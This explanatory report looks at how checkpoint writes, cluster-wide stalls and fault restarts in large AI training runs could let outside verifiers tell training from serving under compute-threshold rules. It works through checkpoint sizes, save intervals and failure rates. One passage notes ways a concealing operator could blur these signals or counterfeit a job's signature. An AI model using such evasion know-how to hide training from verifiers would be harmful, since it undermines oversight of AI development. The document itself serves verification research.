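# Checkpoint writes, synchronized stalls and fault restarts as evidence of large AI training runs

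## How long training runs save, wait and restart

A training run is one continuous computing job that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It runs on many processors at once, often for weeks or months, and saves copies of its state to storage along the way. The processors pause together when one lags or breaks, and after a breakdown the job restarts from the last saved copy. These events can disturb the building's power draw and its storage or network traffic.

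Several proposals for regulating AI depend on outsiders being able to tell whether a data center is training a large model or only running finished ones. Checkpoint writes, synchronized stalls and fault restarts might help them do so. Nobody appears to have tested a classifier based on these signals, so much of the case for using them rests on reasoning from how training works and on measurements that engineers took for other purposes.

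### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, also called iterations, each on a small batch of data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence from the experience of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Each graphics processor (GPU) runs its share of the batch forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward from the error to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The gradients differ because each GPU processes different data, but all the GPUs must apply the same update to keep their copies of the model identical. They therefore exchange gradients over the network, sum or average them, and update their parameters with the result. The next step begins only after this update.

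Engineers call this synchronous training: every processor must finish a step before any can start the next. If processor *i* needs a time *t*ᵢ for its share and the exchange takes *c*, the step lasts roughly

max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ) + *c*,

so the slowest processor sets the pace for all *n*. Large numbers make this worse. Suppose that each processor has one chance in 100,000 of running late in a given step, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is late is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which comes to about 10% for 10,000 processors and 63% for 100,000, a size that the largest jobs now exceed. The same arithmetic applies to breakdowns. There are asynchronous methods that let processors run ahead of each other, but Choukse and colleagues note that these cost accuracy or slow the model's convergence.

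Within each step, GPUs draw much more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients, and this regular rise and fall is called the iteration cadence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts it at about once a second. Choukse and colleagues give a wider range, with up to tens of seconds between dips, depending on the scale of the job.

### What serving does instead

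Inference, or serving, means running a finished model to answer requests, which needs only the forward pass. Requests arrive whenever users send them, and at every step the serving software adds new ones to the batch and drops completed ones. For each request, the model first processes the prompt in a short phase that draws a lot of power, then generates the answer in a longer phase that draws less. A model too big for one GPU runs on a group of GPUs that wait for each other, but separate groups don't need to wait for one another.

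Kimpson and colleagues point out that because serving groups run independently, the fluctuations in the combined load of *M* groups grow only as the square root of *M*, whereas the swings of a synchronous training run grow in proportion to its size. A hundredfold increase in scale multiplies the swing of a training run by a hundred and the fluctuation of a serving site by ten. Their model of serving is based on how the software schedules requests, and they have not checked it against measured traces.

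Serving a model also requires saving little data, because the parameters stay fixed and a copy is already in storage. The working memory built up for each request is disposable. If a server fails, the operator loses the requests it was handling, but the other servers keep running. A replacement server must still read the parameters from storage, which creates a small burst of traffic somewhat like the reload after a training fault.

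### Three marks on different time scales

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters and training state from which a run can resume. For a large model, it can fill terabytes. In a blocking checkpoint, the processors stop computing until the save is complete. In an asynchronous checkpoint, they make a quick local copy and resume computing while the system writes that copy to storage. An outside observer may therefore see little change in power draw during an asynchronous save, even though the full volume of data still goes to storage.

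A cluster-wide stall is any period when all of a job's processors wait at once, for example because of a slow network link, an overheating GPU or late data. A fault restart takes longer. When a component fails, the other processors finish their part of the step and wait for the missing results until the software times out. The operator or an automatic system then repairs or replaces the faulty machine, all processors reload the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the steps it had completed since that save.

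| Event | Rough spacing | Rough length | What an outside record might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step (the cadence) | About a second, sometimes tens of seconds | Part of each step | Large, regular swings in power, if the meter is fast enough |
| Checkpoint | Minutes, sometimes hours | Seconds to minutes | A burst of writes, with a dip in power if the save is blocking |
| Cluster-wide stall | Irregular | Seconds to minutes | Power falls across the whole job at once |
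| Fault restart | Hours on a very large run | Minutes, sometimes longer | Power falls and stays low, then a burst of reads, then the cadence again |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and they vary with the size of the job and the operator's habits. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing for data center operators, provides some direct evidence for the checkpoint row. It describes power that drops steeply during checkpoints and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Choukse and colleagues also list checkpointing and failure recovery among the phases that add to power variation, but they give no timings for restarts.

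Checkpoint writes, synchronized stalls and fault restarts overlap as evidence. A blocking checkpoint causes a cluster-wide stall, and a fault restart begins with one. A verifier who counted the stall, reload and resumption from a single restart as three separate pieces of evidence would overestimate the strength of that evidence.

The cadence is a different signal from all three, and existing work on detecting training from a facility's power focuses mostly on it. Kimpson and colleagues split a power record into 16-second frames, look in each for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and track it as it drifts. They also rescale every frame so that slow changes in overall power are not mistaken for a rhythm. This suits their purpose, but it removes most of what a checkpoint or restart would contribute. In their method, a save that lasts half a minute appears only as a few frames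 without the rhythm.

The two kinds of signal also need different meters. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the cadence is reliably detectable only if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. One-minute averages erase the cadence, but they would still show a ten-minute restart at nearly full depth and a thirty-second pause at half depth or less. The main attraction of the slower marks is that a slow meter can record them, although this conclusion comes from arithmetic and not from a test.

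### Why anyone wants to tell training from serving

Rules on AI often single out large training runs because they produce new, more capable models. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, it performs. A U.S. executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but existing models could stay in service. Under such a treaty, the same GPUs could be used lawfully or unlawfully depending on the job they run, so Scher and colleagues propose that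 chip monitoring start by distinguishing inference from training.

The number of checkpoints and faults available as evidence depends on the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 processors need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would reach the treaty's ban threshold in about 28 hours and the executive order's reporting threshold in nearly four months. With a save every half hour, the shorter run would leave fewer than sixty checkpoints and may have few faults or none, while the longer run would leave more than five thousand checkpoints and give hardware months in which to fail.

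None of the main proposals treats saves, stalls or restarts as a signal for physical monitoring. Under the draft treaty, a country hands over checkpoints, which are copies of the model, on request during an approved run so that inspectors can examine what it is training. The article on verifying chip use lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic, along with inspectors, cameras and the rerunning of declared jobs. Scher and colleagues expect measurements from the perimeter to yield some clues and real assurance to come from a combination of methods.

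In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes using saved parameters as the main evidence of a training run. Firmware would briefly freeze each chip at random moments and record a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory. The owner would keep a transcript of the run, including intermediate checkpoints, and inspectors would check that the transcript accounts for the fingerprints. Shavit notes that the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen, and aims to keep this delay low, though it could be substantial. At the rate in Shavit's worked example, one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would have 1,000 freezes a day, or about one every minute and a half. Someone monitoring the site's power use might treat these pauses as further evidence of training, since at a site serving models each freeze would hold up only one group of chips. Shavit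 does not explore this possibility, and concedes that there is no straightforward way to determine whether a chip is training a neural network or doing an unrelated job.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of physical sensors, which it makes one of six layers of verification. The operator declares its jobs, the verifier checks those declarations, and the sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the hours that the chips were active. In one variant, an hour counts as explained if its physical signature, such as the pattern over time of power draw and of data flowing in and out, matches that of a declared job. A checkpoint could alter both patterns, but the appendix describing this variant does not mention checkpoints as a feature to look for. It also warns that an operator might counterfeit a signature.

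Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more cautious about sensors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they judge that classifying chip activity from power consumption and similar measures is likely to be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors and four include monitoring devices outside the chip. Evidence from pauses and saves would therefore probably be combined with other evidence, and could be useful without being conclusive.

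### The verifier's question

The verifier is the outside party that checks what a data center is running. It holds a record of power, storage or network traffic from a site whose operator declares that it only serves models, and it wants to know how probable it is that a large training run is under way there. In terms of odds:

odds of training after seeing the record = odds beforehand × P(record | training) ÷ P(record | serving)

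The last two terms describe how well a mark separates the two activities. The prior odds come from other information and strongly affect the result. Suppose 10,000 sites are declared as serving, but 100 of them secretly train. A test catches 95% of training sites and has a false-alarm rate (the share of non-training records that it wrongly labels as training) of 1%. It flags 95 of the sites that train and 99 of the 9,900 that don't, so despite the test's apparent accuracy, a flagged site is slightly more likely not to be training.

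A site that mostly serves models may also run some permitted training in the background. Kimpson and colleagues compare two cases, and in both, small training and fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model) use a tenth of the peak computing power. The cases differ only in whether serving or one big training run uses the rest. A checkpoint or restart on its own might come from one of the small jobs, so evidence of a large run also depends on its size relative to the whole site.

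The length of the record also matters. The five-minute windows that Kimpson and colleagues use contain hundreds of training steps, but each has only about a one-in-six chance of catching the start of a half-hourly checkpoint and rarely includes a fault. A verifier has to watch for hours or days to detect checkpoints and faults reliably.

A verifier can also check whether the record departs from what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026) does this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a detector fitted only to recordings of permitted work. The detector needs no examples of training, which helps when the verifier cannot foresee every disguise. However, the experiment used a single GPU, so its recordings could not include stalls from GPUs waiting for one another.

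How useful this evidence is depends on the operator, the party that runs the data center and its jobs. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish a compliant operator, who runs only the declared serving, a benign one, who trains without caring whether the meter reveals it, and a concealing one, who trains, knows how the detector works and changes the job to evade it. For the slower marks, the labels cooperative, indifferent and concealing fit better, since a compliant operator can also help the verifier, for example by producing the maintenance log that explains why half a hall went offline. With such an operator, the verifier's main concern is false alarms.

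An operator indifferent to detection should leave marks whose strength depends only on its engineering. It saves often to limit how much work a failure can destroy, and if it uses asynchronous checkpoints for speed, the dips in power will be shallow even though it isn't trying to hide them. A concealing operator can weaken the marks further, for instance by spreading its writes evenly over time or by running pointless arithmetic on the processors during a pause. It has less control over when its hardware fails. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a run's power signal, but all of them targeted the cadence, so the overhead of hiding saves and restarts remains unmeasured.

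Which records a verifier can trust also depends on who is hiding the training run. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish the cloud tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only its own software, from the hardware operator, who controls the full software stack and job scheduling. If a tenant is hiding the run, the cloud company can check its own storage and network logs. A hardware operator controls those logs, so the only record the verifier can trust may be a power meter that the verifier owns and has sealed.

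## Calculating the size and timing of checkpoint writes

To look for checkpoints in a site's records, a verifier needs to know roughly how much data a save moves, how long it stalls the processors and how soon the next one should follow. The verifier can calculate the amount of data from the number of parameters with simple arithmetic. The timing is harder to predict, because each operator weighs the overhead of saving against the work it would lose in a failure, and because engineers have spent years making saves less disruptive.

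### From processor memory to shared storage

A training run keeps its state in the memory of thousands of GPUs and their host computers. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what ByteDance saves in each checkpoint. The GPUs hold the parameters and the optimizer state, a running record that the training algorithm uses to turn gradients into updates. The hosts hold the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule.

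A typical save moves this state in stages:

1. Each GPU copies its share into its host's memory.
2. The host converts the copy into files and puts them on a local disk or in a reserved part of its memory.
3. The host uploads the files to shared storage, a separate group of servers that every machine in the cluster can reach.
4. The machines confirm that all the files have arrived, which makes the checkpoint usable.

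Only the first copy, from GPU to host, needs the GPUs, and it can be quick. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 5.7 TB, or 630 MB for each of 8,960 GPUs. The link between GPU and host in one ByteDance test cluster ran at 30 GB/s, and copying 630 MB at that speed would take about 0.02 seconds. The upload takes far longer because all 5.7 TB has to go into one storage system.

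Unlike a blocking checkpoint, an asynchronous one stalls the GPUs for at most the first copy, and often for only part of it. *Checkmate* (2025) explains that the parameters don't change during the forward and backward passes, so the copy can run alongside them. The GPUs wait only if the copy is unfinished when the next update is due.

Preparing a save can take longer than copying the data. Wan and colleagues found that collecting the position in the training data paused training for around 8 seconds in one setup, and they removed the pause by collecting it a step early. Planning which machine should write what took 62 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. Their software does this once per session and reuses the plan, so a restarted run presumably has to plan again, and its first save could take about a minute longer than later ones.

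### How engineers shortened the stall

*CheckFreq* (2021) split each save into a snapshot, which goes into a memory buffer, and a slower write to disk that overlaps with training. It also adjusted the saving frequency automatically. Remote storage still had limited bandwidth, so *Gemini*, by Wang, Jia and colleagues (unrelated to Google's models of that name), kept checkpoints in the hosts' memory and sent copies to other machines over spare capacity in the training network. If one machine fails, another still has a copy of the failed machine's share of the state.

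*DataStates-LLM* (2024) reserves a buffer in each host and makes training wait only when an earlier copy is still pending. A later version, *DataStates-LLM* (2026), groups the pieces of state in that buffer because handling them one at a time can make an asynchronous save slower than a blocking one.

ByteDance has since cut the stall to hundredths of a second. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system, ByteRobust, that can save a checkpoint after every training step. ByteRobust writes to the memory and local disks of the training machines and sends backup copies to partner machines when the network is idle. The table compares measured stalls.

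| Method | Model and GPUs | Stall per save | Time to finish the save | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's distributed save | 4 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | 61 s | 236 s | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteCheckpoint | 4 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | 0.38 s | 24 s | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteCheckpoint | 405 billion parameters, 8,960 GPUs | 0.59 s | 51 s | Wan and colleagues |
| Blocking save | 256 billion parameters, 16,384 GPUs | 13 s | Not given | *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* |
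| Gemini's method | 256 billion parameters, 16,384 GPUs | 0.18 s | Not given | *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* |
| ByteRobust | 256 billion parameters, 16,384 GPUs | 0.02 s | Not given | *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* |

PyTorch supports asynchronous saving, yet in this case it held up a small model for a minute because the GPUs first had to exchange pieces of optimizer state. An operator can therefore call its checkpoints asynchronous in good faith even when they cause long stalls.

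Nvidia's report on its video and robotics models, *Cosmos 3* (2026), gives figures for background saving in a production run. Saves averaged 72 seconds for the smaller model and 167 seconds for the larger, with individual saves as long as 736 seconds. Compared with blocking saves every 30 minutes, background saving cut total training time by 4% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger. Stopping for 167 seconds every half hour would take up about 9% of training time, so background saving seems to have removed nearly all of the stall.

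Power engineers describe saves differently. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, write that a checkpoint forces the whole cluster to pause, with a steep drop in power. Ma, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling*, cite a cluster of 2,336 GPUs whose power draw fell from about 0.45 MW to below 0.3 MW, and they simulate pauses of 90 to 150 seconds. These descriptions fit blocking saves, which some operators evidently still use. But a half-second stall is no longer than the ordinary power dips between training steps, and a 0.02-second stall would not stand out among them. The absence of a visible checkpoint dip is therefore weak evidence against training.

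The upload to shared storage is harder to avoid than the stall. In-memory saves send nothing to shared storage, and their only traffic between machines travels over the training network, mixed with the gradients. But an operator that also tests intermediate checkpoints on separate machines and passes them to later training stages has to put at least some full copies of the model in shared storage. ByteDance works this way, and Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 cases in six months in which test jobs had to rearrange a saved checkpoint to fit their own machines.

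### How many bytes a checkpoint holds

Most large runs compute with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. A single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the software also keeps a full-precision copy of every parameter, at 4 bytes. Adam, the most common optimizer, adds two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, at 4 bytes each. The total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes. For 405 billion parameters:

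405 × 10⁹ × 14 = 5.67 × 10¹² bytes, or about 5.7 TB.

The size of a checkpoint doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. A run on more GPUs trains more identical copies of the model in parallel, but the operator has to save only one, as Lockwood (2025), who works for the storage company VAST Data, points out in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses simulated checkpoints of 105 GB for 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion and 5.29 TB for 405 billion. These sizes come to about 13 bytes per parameter if a gigabyte is a billion bytes. The benchmark's gigabytes are probably binary ones of 1.074 billion bytes, like those in its speed scores, which would make all three sizes between 14.0 and 14.1 bytes per parameter. The figures for its largest models are rougher. For a trillion parameters, MLCommons gives 15 TB, while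 slides from OpenSFS (2026), an association for users of large file systems, give 18 TB. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports a test with 1.25 trillion parameters that wrote 877.52 binary gigabytes per second for 17.74 seconds, or 13.4 bytes per parameter.

Other choices of number format move the total further from 14, as this arithmetic shows:

| What the save contains | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
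|---|---|---|
| Everything, in the usual formats | 14 | 5.7 TB |
| Everything, with 8-bit working weights | 13 | 5.3 TB |
| Full-precision copy and optimizer averages only | 12 | 4.9 TB |
| Everything, with 16-bit optimizer averages | 10 | 4.1 TB |
| Everything, with 8-bit optimizer averages | 8 | 3.2 TB |
| 16-bit working weights only | 2 | 0.8 TB |

An operator can leave the working weights out of a checkpoint because rounding the full-precision copy recreates them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves them out when it gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. The optimizer's format affects the checkpoint's size more than the format of the working weights does, because the optimizer's averages make up over half of the total. A save of the working weights alone is enough to run the model but not to resume training properly.

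Checkpoint size is a poor guide to the computation behind mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) but need all of them saved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. At 14 bytes per parameter, its checkpoint would fill 7.0 TB, more than the 5.7 TB for a conventional model with 405 billion parameters.

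Beam writes larger bursts than the largest version of Llama 3, but its initial training used less computation. A common rule is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens of initial training. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as much, for the Llama 3 model, a conventional model with 405 billion parameters. A verifier who estimated computation from burst size would therefore put the two runs in the wrong order, which matters because the legal thresholds are in FLOP.

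### Comparing the estimate with Llama 3

Meta published storage figures for that run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 GB per checkpoint. The storage system could sustain 2 TB/s and peak at 7 TB/s, and checkpoint writes saturated it for short periods.

Multiplying the upper figure of 4 GB by 16,384 GPUs gives 65.5 TB, nearly twelve times the calculated 5.7 TB. Most likely, 4 GB was the maximum and most GPUs saved much less. Splitting 5.7 TB evenly would give each GPU about 350 MB, well inside Meta's range. With a very uneven split, about 1,400 GPUs could save the entire checkpoint at 4 GB each while the rest saved almost nothing.

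Meta trained 128 copies of the model in parallel, each on 128 GPUs. If one group of 128 had written the whole checkpoint, each GPU would have saved 44 GB, far above the reported maximum, so Meta must have spread the writing across more GPUs. The very small saves are harder to explain. Some GPUs may have skipped data that others were already saving, or the reported range may include the smaller Llama models. Meta's figures are consistent with 14 bytes per parameter but don't confirm it, because Meta gives neither a total nor an average.

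At Meta's sustained speed, 5.7 TB takes 2.8 seconds to write, or 0.8 seconds at peak speed. ByteDance needed 51 seconds for a model of the same size, an average of about 110 GB/s. The Aurora supercomputer finished a simulated save of Llama 3's largest model in under 10 seconds, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. Because the length of a burst depends heavily on the storage system, a verifier has to measure the volume of data written to estimate the model's size.

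### How often it pays to save

Saving too often wastes time on saves, while saving too rarely wastes the work that a failure destroys. Let *C* be the computing time lost to each save, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saves then take up a fraction *C*/*T* of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, which adds a loss of *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is

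*L* = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, and so

*T* = √(2*CM*).

This is the Young-Daly formula. It assumes that failures arrive at random and that *C* is much smaller than *M*. It omits the time needed to repair and reload because that time doesn't depend on *T*. Engineers still use the formula. For example, *GoCkpt* (2025) applies it to choose the number of steps between saves.

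Llama 3's largest run stopped unexpectedly once every 11,135 seconds on average, or about every three hours. With that value of *M*, the formula gives:

| Computing time lost per save | Best interval | Share of the run lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 13.6 minutes | 7.3% |
| 3 s | 4.3 minutes | 2.3% |
| 0.59 s (ByteCheckpoint's stall) | 1.9 minutes | 1.0% |
| 0.02 s (ByteRobust's stall) | 21 seconds | 0.2% |

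Asynchronous saving limits how often the operator can save, because a checkpoint can't be used until its upload finishes. If the upload takes 51 seconds, as it did for ByteDance's largest model, the operator can't usefully start a new one every 21 seconds. Very frequent saves are practical only if they stay in the machines' memory or on their local disks.

Planning figures from the storage industry are similar. MLCommons recommends about twenty saves between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 processors, and allows 28 seconds for each. The Young-Daly formula would put 28-second saves about 13 minutes apart. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, projects 50 to 60 failures a day and sets a target of one save every 30 to 40 seconds to limit wasted time to 2.5%. The formula gives the same interval if each save takes about half a second.

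The intervals operators report for shared storage are much longer. Nvidia assumes a save every 30 minutes in its figures for Cosmos 3. In a training run for a model that Lockwood puts at 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached VAST's storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to arrive. If those runs failed about as often as Llama 3's, saves timed by the formula would be several times as frequent, because an asynchronous save uses so little computing time.

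Lockwood's explanation is that operators save at two levels. They write frequent checkpoints to disks inside the training machines and copy only some of them to shared storage. The local checkpoints survive most failures, so the shared ones are needed only when a whole machine is lost, which Lockwood puts at 5% of failures in Meta's run. Failures that require a shared checkpoint would then happen about every 62 hours, one-twentieth as often as failures overall. At that rate, a save that takes 3 seconds should come every 19 minutes and one that takes 30 seconds every 61 minutes, and the reported intervals fall between the two. Lockwood infers this practice from what arrives at the storage system, since VAST can't see inside the GPU machines, but it fits the numbers well. It suggests that a verifier watching shared storage should look for bursts every half hour or so, even if the run saves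 far more often.

### Working backward from a burst

A verifier has to run this calculation in reverse, dividing the volume of a burst, *V*, by the bytes stored per parameter, *b*, to estimate the number of parameters in the model. Lockwood did this for 40 production runs by grouping checkpoints that seemed to belong to the same run and dividing their typical size by 14 bytes per parameter. Lockwood gives an uncertainty of about 15% either way, which covers formats from roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter.

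A verifier can't assume that the format falls within that range. A burst of 5.7 TB could come from 405 billion parameters at 14 bytes each, 570 billion at 10 or 710 billion at 8. If it contained only 16-bit working weights, the model would have 2.8 trillion parameters. The operator could remove most of this uncertainty by declaring its number formats, and inspectors could check the declaration against a single saved file.

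The interval between bursts, *T*, is much less informative. In principle, a verifier could use it to estimate the time between failures, *M* = *T*²/(2*C*), and from that the number of processors. But *C*, the training time lost to each save, is hard to observe from outside. An interval of 13.6 minutes fits a loss of 30 seconds per save with a failure every three hours, or 3 seconds per save with a failure every 31 hours. Operators also have little reason to choose the exact optimum, since saving twice or half as often raises the total time lost by only a quarter. And with saves at two levels, the interval on shared storage mostly reflects how often the operator expects to lose a whole machine.

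Partial saves can make the size estimate far too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts incremental saves, which contain only what has changed, at 5 to 20 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Dividing by 14 bytes per parameter would give an estimate of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, at most one-fiftieth of the model's actual size. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only selected layers each time, and *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks checkpoints by dropping some values and storing others in fewer bits.

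LayerCheck and the guide's figures concern post-training, the shorter stage that adapts a model after its main training, and these methods may work less well in the main stage. There, Adam changes nearly every parameter at every step, so a save containing only the exact changes would be almost as large as a full one. The operator would have to discard some information to get a small file.

Partial and compressed saves make a model look smaller than it is, so a verifier should give most weight to the largest burst that recurs. Two jobs that save at the same moment would make the model look larger than it is, but they're unlikely to coincide every time. Full saves from one run should also be nearly identical in size, because the number of parameters stays fixed, whereas partial or compressed saves can vary in size with their content.

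The reload after a failure is another way to check the size of the training state, because the machines must recover all of it before they can continue, however the operator divided or compressed its saves. If they read it from shared storage, the volume read helps to show how much state the run needs, although compression can still make the state look smaller than it is. The volume can also be larger than the state. Nvidia's engineers found that, with default settings, each process had to read every checkpoint file to recover data that another process had saved. If the machines recover from each other's memory, as ByteRobust allows, there may be no reload from shared storage to measure.

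## Estimating how often a run stops and how long it stays down

The fullest public record of interruptions in a large training run comes from Llama 3's largest run, which is also the source of the three-hour failure interval in the calculations above. A verifier can use this record to estimate how many restarts to expect and how long they last. Records from other operators show how far off that estimate can be.

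### What stopped Llama 3

In 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the causes of the other 419, which fall into these groups:

| Cause | Stops | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
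| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of host computers | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other host parts, such as disks and power supplies | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication time-outs of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |

These shares are recalculated from the counts because one of Meta's published percentages is wrong. Meta gives 30.1% for the 148 faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The error is almost certainly in the percentage rather than the count, because the counts add up to 419 while the published percentages add up to only 94.9%. Correcting it raises Meta's total for all GPU problems from 58.7% to 64.0%.

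Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so the run stopped unexpectedly once every 3.1 hours on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* gives 2.78 hours as the interval between Meta's hardware failures, but that is 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which puts hardware failures about four hours apart.

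Meta still achieved more than 90% effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. It therefore lost at most 130 hours, or about 17 minutes per interruption. The average outage must have been shorter than that, because the lost time also includes pauses for checkpoints and steps repeated after each reload. GPUs run at full speed during repeated steps, so from outside these steps look like ordinary training. Automation handled nearly every stop, and only three required significant manual work by Meta's staff.

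### What other operators report

Runs of different sizes are easier to compare in GPU-hours per stop, which is the number of GPUs multiplied by the average time between stops. Llama 3 had 50,700 GPU-hours per stop.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The researchers counted 6.50 failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day in RSC-1 and 2.34 in RSC-2. These counts exclude crashes that they could not trace to the machines or the system around them.

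ByteDance's earlier paper, *MegaScale* (2024), describes a production run that recovered from failures more than 100 times in several weeks, which is too vague to turn into a rate. In a later paper, ByteDance reported 175 incidents in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs and 125 in a one-month run on the same number. Engineers caused 20 and 31 of these on purpose, to change code or data, which leaves 155 and 94 unexpected stops. The shorter run trained a mixture-of-experts model, and ByteDance says that the many custom optimizations in such models lead to more rollbacks and restarts.

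New hardware fails more often. *SIGMA* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a cluster of recently introduced accelerators that at first had 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 processors. The median time to failure for the largest jobs was 2.67 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the company Lablup, describes training a model on 60 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Twenty-three sessions ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, including some that operators stopped.

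The largest runs on record are Meta's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes.

| Run or cluster | Processors | Average time between stops | Processor-hours per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
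| Meta, RSC-1 | Up to 4,096 A100s | 7.2 h at 4,096 | 29,500 |
| Meta, RSC-2 | Up to 1,024 A100s | 80 h at 1,024 | 82,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 h | 50,700 |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 13.9 h | 134,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month run | 9,600 | 7.7 h | 73,500 |
| Microsoft, new accelerators | About 1,600 | 4.3 h | 7,000 |
| Lablup | 480 B200s | 56 h | 27,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 h | 83,500 |
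| Meta, largest scale | 100,000 | 18 min | 30,000 |

The last column is calculated from the operators' figures, and the operators don't all count the same events. Even so, the values vary widely, by a factor of five among established kinds of GPU and by a factor of nearly twenty when Microsoft's new accelerators are included.

Some older figures are out of date. Kokolis and colleagues used the RSC-1 rate to project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job with 16,384 GPUs, but Llama 3's training run went 3.1 hours between stops on newer chips. Llama 3's rate of 3.8 stops per 1,000 servers per day is also out of date, at about two-thirds more than Meta later recorded on 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation used to be Meta's main cause of stops but now accounts for only 7.4%, because engineers fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs early. Memory faults are now the most common cause,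 at 22.9%.

Failure rates do not necessarily fall over time. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. Meta's figure is 18 minutes, or nearly three times as often. Salpekar and colleagues call that figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. The difference in rates could come from links between buildings, or from using new machines before engineers had weeded out the bad ones, but this is a guess.

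### From one processor to a million

If each GPU halts the run once every *H* hours on average, and failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, then *N* GPUs stop the run once every *H*/*N* hours on average, because their failure rates add up. *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, from the research organization Epoch AI, takes *H* = 50,000 from the Llama 3 record and calculates one stop every three hours at 16,384 GPUs, every half hour at 100,000 and every three minutes at a million. By this formula, a run on 2,048 GPUs would stop about once a day.

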